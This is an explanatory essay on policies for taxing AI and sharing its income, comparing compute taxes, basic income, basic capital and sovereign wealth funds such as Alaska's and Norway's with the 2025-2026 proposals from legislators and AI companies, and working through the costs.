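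A tax aimed at job cuts falls on business use, which Korinek and Lockwood would exempt. Its two aims also conflict, because the more job cuts it prevents, the less money it raises for people who still lose their jobs. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Elena Patel criticize lawmakers for choosing between taxes before deciding what a tax is for. The economist Simon Johnson, whom the Cato Institute (2026) quotes disapprovingly, does state a purpose. He thinks a compute tax is worth considering "in order to slow down automation".

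Lawmakers also have to define what they are taxing. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act puts a price on "computational processing" and measures it in units of 10 kilobytes of data, which Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, considers an odd choice. File size is a poor measure of the work that went into a file, since a difficult mathematical proof can take up less space than a holiday photograph. An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* doubts that anyone can say exactly what one robot or one token is.

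The think tank ITIF argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) that supporters of a compute tax overlook its economic cost. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, also rejects special taxes on AI, but still recommends moving towards consumption taxes however the technology develops. That is close to Korinek and Lockwood's advice for the first stage, and it avoids the need to define a token.

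TaxProf Blog's *How to Tax AI* describes the most radical proposal, Senator Bernie Sanders's one-time tax, which leading AI companies would pay by giving half of their shares to a public fund. A company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it went public, would owe $750 billion in shares. In theory, this is one of the least harmful ways to raise money, because a tax that nobody expected can't discourage investments that companies have already made.

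After a surprise tax on existing capital, investors would fear another. If they thought there was a 1 in 5 chance of a second levy that took half the value of their capital, they would expect to lose a tenth of the value of whatever they built next. Korinek and Lockwood consider such a tax impractical for this reason, and prefer that governments buy shares in AI companies before most of the gains have arrived.

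## Paying it out: cash, shares or public services

A government can share machine income by taxing the owners and paying everyone cash (universal basic income). It can also give people shares in the machines (universal basic capital), or keep the shares itself and pay out what they earn. Someone who receives $12,000 a year might own shares worth $240,000, or might own nothing and depend on the government's budget each year.

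| Scheme | Who holds the asset | What makes the payment grow | What a recipient can sell or lose | How a government could cut it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Private owners, whom the government taxes | A vote, or a rule tying it to output | Nothing to sell; the payment can stop | Let it lag behind growth |
| Basic capital | Each person | Company profits | The shares, if the law allows; they can also lose value | Tax the dividends or cancel the shares |
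| Public wealth fund | The state | The fund's returns | Nothing to sell; the dividend can fall | Spend the returns on something else |
| Public compute | The state | More chips and better software | Perhaps unused computing time | Ration it, or reserve it for the army |
| Windfall pledge | The AI company | Profits above a threshold | Nothing to sell; the profits may never come | Tax the profits first |
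| Free services | The state or its contractors | Bigger budgets or cheaper machines | Nothing to sell; people who emigrate lose them | Let quality fall or queues lengthen |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, long favoured a basic income but now prefers "universal basic compute", according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). People would receive access to AI's productive power instead of a fixed sum of cash. Most would presumably rent it back to a company. In Restrepo's model the value of a unit of compute eventually levels off, so a fixed amount of compute would stop gaining value, while a fixed share of all compute would grow with the economy.

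A windfall clause is an AI company's promise, made in advance, to share exceptional profits. Suppose a company pledged half of all profits above $1 trillion a year. If it made $1.5 trillion in profit, it would owe $250 billion, or about $30 for each person in the world. Such a promise is easy to make while huge profits seem unlikely, but shareholders would have a strong reason to escape it if the profits arrived.

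Free services protect people against rising prices. If rents tripled, $12,000 a year might no longer pay for a home, while a tenant with a free flat would still have one. But if she would rather live with her sister, she can't exchange the flat for something else. Epoch AI sees the choice among these schemes as a version of the familiar debate over whether governments should provide goods directly or give people money to buy them.

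### What $12,000 each would cost

The United States has about 340 million residents, so paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost about $4.1 trillion. GDP is about $32 trillion. The table's figures hold population and prices constant as output grows.

| GDP | Cost of $12,000 each | Share of GDP | Payment if the share stayed at 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 trillion (now) | $4.1 trillion | 13% | $12,000 |
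| $64 trillion (twice) | $4.1 trillion | 6.4% | $24,000 |
| $320 trillion (ten times) | $4.1 trillion | 1.3% | $120,000 |

At today's GDP, the payment would cost about half of what all American taxes now raise. The net burden would be smaller, because many people would get back what they paid. If a flat tax of 13% on all income covered the cost, someone with an income of $50,000 would pay $6,500 and receive $12,000, while someone with an income of $200,000 would pay $26,000 and receive $12,000.

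With ten times the output, the payment would be easy to afford, but it would buy less housing if rents rose with output.

A wealth fund that pays out 5% of its value each year would need about $82 trillion to make the same payment.

### Basic income or basic capital

In their survey of redistributive policies, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka point out that a fixed payment soon becomes irrelevant in a growing economy, so the law has to tie it to output or capital. Shares need no such rule, because dividends grow with the capital behind them.

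Suppose a basic income and a package of shares both pay $12,000 at first, and machine income then grows by 10% a year. After 25 years the shares pay $130,000. The basic income pays the same if the law raises it at the same rate, but only $82,000 if it rises by 8% a year. Growiec and colleagues expect the owners of capital to lobby for the basic income to grow more slowly than machine income. They also think owners would have more reason to hide their capital or move it abroad under a basic income than if everyone held shares directly.

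Cash payments and shares can produce the same incomes. If a government taxed capital income at close to 100% and divided the money equally, everyone would receive about what they would get from owning an equal share of all the machines. But a few people would still own and control the machines, and they could campaign to end the tax.

Growiec and colleagues insist that people must not be able to sell their basic capital or accumulate other people's, or the scheme would stop reducing inequality. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many sold them cheaply to dealers and factory managers. Trammell and Patel similarly suggest that governments might need to cap the rate of spending to stop people from using up their capital.

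But a share that nobody can sell doesn't help much in an emergency. If it also carries no vote, its holder has only a right to the dividend, which is very close to a basic income that rises automatically.

Somebody also has to provide the shares. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan by Garman (2025) that would require large companies to transfer part of their stock-market value to a fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Growiec and colleagues suggest that basic capital could let a country avoid harmful taxes on capital. That may be true if the government buys the shares, but a compulsory transfer is itself a tax on capital.

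They also claim that a basic income alone leaves inequality unchanged, because it adds the same amount to everyone's income. To test this, suppose one person has an income of 10 and another has 90, and each then receives 50.

| | Before | Each receives 50 | 50% tax on both, shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 10 and 90 | 60 and 140 | 30 and 70 |
| Gap | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Variance | 1,600 | 1,600 | 400 |
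| Variance after dividing incomes by their average | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The claim is correct for the gap and for the ordinary variance. But Growiec and colleagues use a measure that first divides each income by the average, so doubling everyone's income leaves it unchanged. On that measure, inequality falls by three quarters, because the payment doubles the average income. They say in a footnote that the Gini coefficient would be "slightly affected", but here it halves.

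In this test, each person receives 50 that nobody has to fund. The last column shows a payment that the two people fund through a 50% tax, and their relative incomes end up exactly the same as with the unfunded payment. Growiec and colleagues are still right that the effect of a real basic income depends on who pays for it. If each person had to pay 50 to receive 50, their incomes would not change.

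### How Alaska and Norway share oil money

Two large funds already turn income from a resource into a lasting public asset. Alaska's constitution has required since 1976 that at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties go into the Alaska Permanent Fund. Six trustees appointed by the governor oversee a state corporation that invests the money. The legislature can't spend the principal unless voters change the constitution, but it can spend the earnings by a simple majority.

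The yearly dividend comes out of those earnings, so it competes with schools and roads for money. After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, which left each resident with $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto. Since 2018, the state has drawn about 5% of the fund's average value each year to pay for both dividends and public services. In 2025 the draw came to roughly $5,000 per resident, and the state paid out $1,000 of that as a dividend.

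Norway uses its fund to help finance the government's budget rather than pay dividends to individuals. The state collects 78% of oil companies' profits in tax, owns stakes in oil fields and holds two thirds of the energy company Equinor. All of its net oil and gas income goes into the fund. The finance ministry sets the rules, and a branch of the central bank invests all the money outside Norway. Parliament can spend the expected return, which it estimates at 3% a year, and this covers about a quarter of the budget.

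The fund was worth about $2 trillion in late 2025, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. If Norway paid out the 3% in cash, each person would receive nearly $11,000 a year. It spends the money on public services instead. Texas and New Mexico mostly do the same, and Fortune (2026) reports that they use their funds mainly for education. Norwegians therefore have no personal claim to defend, and the 3% limit is a political agreement that parliament could abandon. So far, parties of both left and right have largely kept to it.

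Both governments could claim the oil without discouraging anyone from creating it, but an AI fund would claim something that companies are still building, which might discourage them from building it.

### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would apply the Alaskan idea to AI through a one-time tax on the shares of AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. The fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone over $1,000 a year at first, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, and they would use the fund's votes to block company decisions they thought harmful.

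The payment depends on the fund being able to pay out 5% of its value each year. Some leading AI companies don't yet make a profit, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise the money. The fund would own half of each company, so it would also lose money if the companies lost value. If share prices halved, a payment of $1,030 would fall to $515. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office is therefore misleading when it says that the companies would bear such losses rather than the federal government.

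Growth could eventually make the dividend large. If AI shares returned 8% a year and the fund paid out 5%, the payment would grow by about 3% a year and take more than 80 years to reach $12,000. With a 20% return, the payment would reach that amount in about 18 years. Courts may strike down the bill before then. A congressional report warned that it could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

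President Trump has also spoken in favour of public stakes, telling reporters in June, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). His administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but there was no legal mechanism for giving Americans shares in AI companies, according to Stan (2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of the company (Abdullahi 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). At a valuation of $850 billion, that stake would be worth $125 per resident. A fund that held the stake and paid out 5% of its value each year would send each resident about $6 a year.

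OpenAI's plan is broader but less definite. Its ideas paper (OpenAI, 2025) proposed giving local communities a stake in the success of nearby AI infrastructure. In April 2026 the company suggested a public wealth fund, new taxes on AI-driven returns and automated labour, and a four-day week. The fund would include citizens who have no investments, according to the passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The plan does not specify where the fund's first money would come from. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* suggests that tax rates or dividend formulas could adapt as conditions change.

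If unemployment reached 10%, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would put expanded unemployment insurance first. If unemployment rose to unprecedented levels, the company would look for new tax revenue and ways to share it, which might include a basic income or a wealth fund. Anthropic has also committed $200 million to research on such policies. Fortune (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested funding a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, and that in January he suggested a private alternative, in which companies keep paying employees long after their work has lost its economic value. The private alternative would help people who worked for a rich company when machines took over, but not their children.

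Elon Musk wants the federal government to send cheques for a "universal HIGH INCOME", and argues that robots would produce so much that prices wouldn't rise. Other proposals would spend the money on particular needs. Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would use taxes on technology companies' profits to deal with job losses, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). Representative Greg Casar's token tax would also fund infrastructure and care of the elderly, Osmonbekov reports, creating jobs that machines couldn't yet do.

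Korinek and Lockwood favour buying a stake early because it works as insurance. Suppose a government puts $1 trillion into AI shares. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares may lose most of their value, but people still have jobs and pay taxes on their wages. If AI replaces most workers, the shares may be worth $10 trillion just as revenue from taxes on wages collapses. Like other insurance, this has a price. The government has to raise the $1 trillion, and today's share prices already reflect some hope of success.

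Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance too, against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A government with a large stake would lose money by regulating strictly. If a safety rule cut the value of Sanders's fund by 10%, voters would notice that each American's dividend had fallen by about $100 a year.

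### When owners no longer need workers

Every compulsory scheme depends on the public being able to make the owners of machines pay. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that people may lose that power along with their jobs. A government funded by taxes on wages benefits when its people are healthy and educated, and employers need workers, who can strike. If machines did the work, governments and companies would not need most people for their income, and would have less reason to spend money on them or listen to them.

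The comparison is with the "resource curse" of states that live on oil. A ruler whose money comes from a few wells can neglect schools, buy off rivals and pay soldiers to suppress everyone else. Ross (2001) found that countries rich in oil tended to be less democratic, but Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over time and found no evidence that oil had made them less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered its largest fields.

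Being needed is also not enough to secure a share. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, migrants do most of the work but have no vote and no claim on the oil money, while citizens receive free healthcare and well-paid public jobs. A person's share there depends more on citizenship than on usefulness. But the rulers decide how generous to be, and they still rely on human soldiers and officials, whom machines could eventually replace.

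Trammell and Patel discuss an older version of the argument. Acemoglu and Robinson (2009) held that democracy spread because industry gave economic power to many workers who could easily organise. Garfinkel (2021) inferred that if AI takes away this economic power, workers will lose their political power too. Trammell and Patel agree that a ruling elite with a robot army could suppress a revolt without popular support.

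However, they expect redistribution to become easier for as long as democracy lasts. Society would no longer need to reward hard work, and voters tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than pay. Most Americans already think AI companies should hand over half their stock, according to *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026). Retired people, for example, can do well without working because they vote in large numbers and governments rarely dare to cut their pensions. But this doesn't answer Drago and Laine's doubt that votes would keep their power.

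Trammell and Patel also reply that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. AI may give many more people the means to do serious damage, for example with an engineered virus. They don't want anybody to be able to bring down the world, but they think a society could deliberately preserve enough widely shared power for people to demand a say. They compare this to people having to start going to the gym when machines took over physical work.

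This is the weakest part of their case. A government that feared engineered viruses would try to take that power away from everybody, and most people would want it to succeed. They don't describe a safer substitute, although their preference for spreading ownership of capital suggests one. Voting shares would let people replace a company's managers, which a basic income alone would not. Sanders's bill would give the votes to commissioners.

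Owners in a much larger economy might also share voluntarily, because doing so would cost them little. Amodei made "a pragmatic argument", as he called it, to billionaires in January 2026, warning that they would get a badly designed tax if they didn't support a well-designed one. In Axios's view, the AI leaders who propose payouts know how dangerous the politics of extreme wealth could become. That fear gives them a reason to share only while the public can still threaten them, which is an argument for settling the terms early. Alaska's experience suggests putting the terms in a constitution. The state's constitution protects its fund's principal, which has survived, but not the dividend, which has lost value.

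### Countries that own few machines

A national scheme helps only the people of that nation. Sanders's dividend would go to people in America, although customers worldwide would pay the companies that fund it. Growiec and colleagues note that in a country whose machines belong to foreigners, measured inequality might even fall, because the income that would have made a few residents rich goes abroad, leaving the country poorer.

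Such a country could tax what the machines earn there, but the owners might move them. Under Garman's plan, companies would instead contribute shares according to how much they sell in each country. If Kenya accounted for 1% of a company's sales, it could claim 1% of the shares the company gave up. A country with a large market could insist on this, but if a small one did, the company might stop selling there.

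Norway shows that a country can live partly on income from machines in other countries, because its fund owns only foreign assets. But Norway had oil to start with. Suppose a country with an income of $1,000 per person saved 5% of it each year and earned a 10% return. After 20 years, its fund would hold about $2,900 per person, enough to pay each person about $143 a year, which would be a real improvement but wouldn't replace lost wages.

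Growiec and colleagues cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari's view that a world without human labour would need a global basic income. Trammell and Patel agree that sharing between countries would become more valuable, but consider it even more utopian than a worldwide tax on capital. Paying every person in the world $1,000 a year would cost about 7% of world output now, and 0.7% if output grew tenfold. Since 1970 the United Nations has asked rich countries to give 0.7% of their income in aid, and on average they give less than half that.
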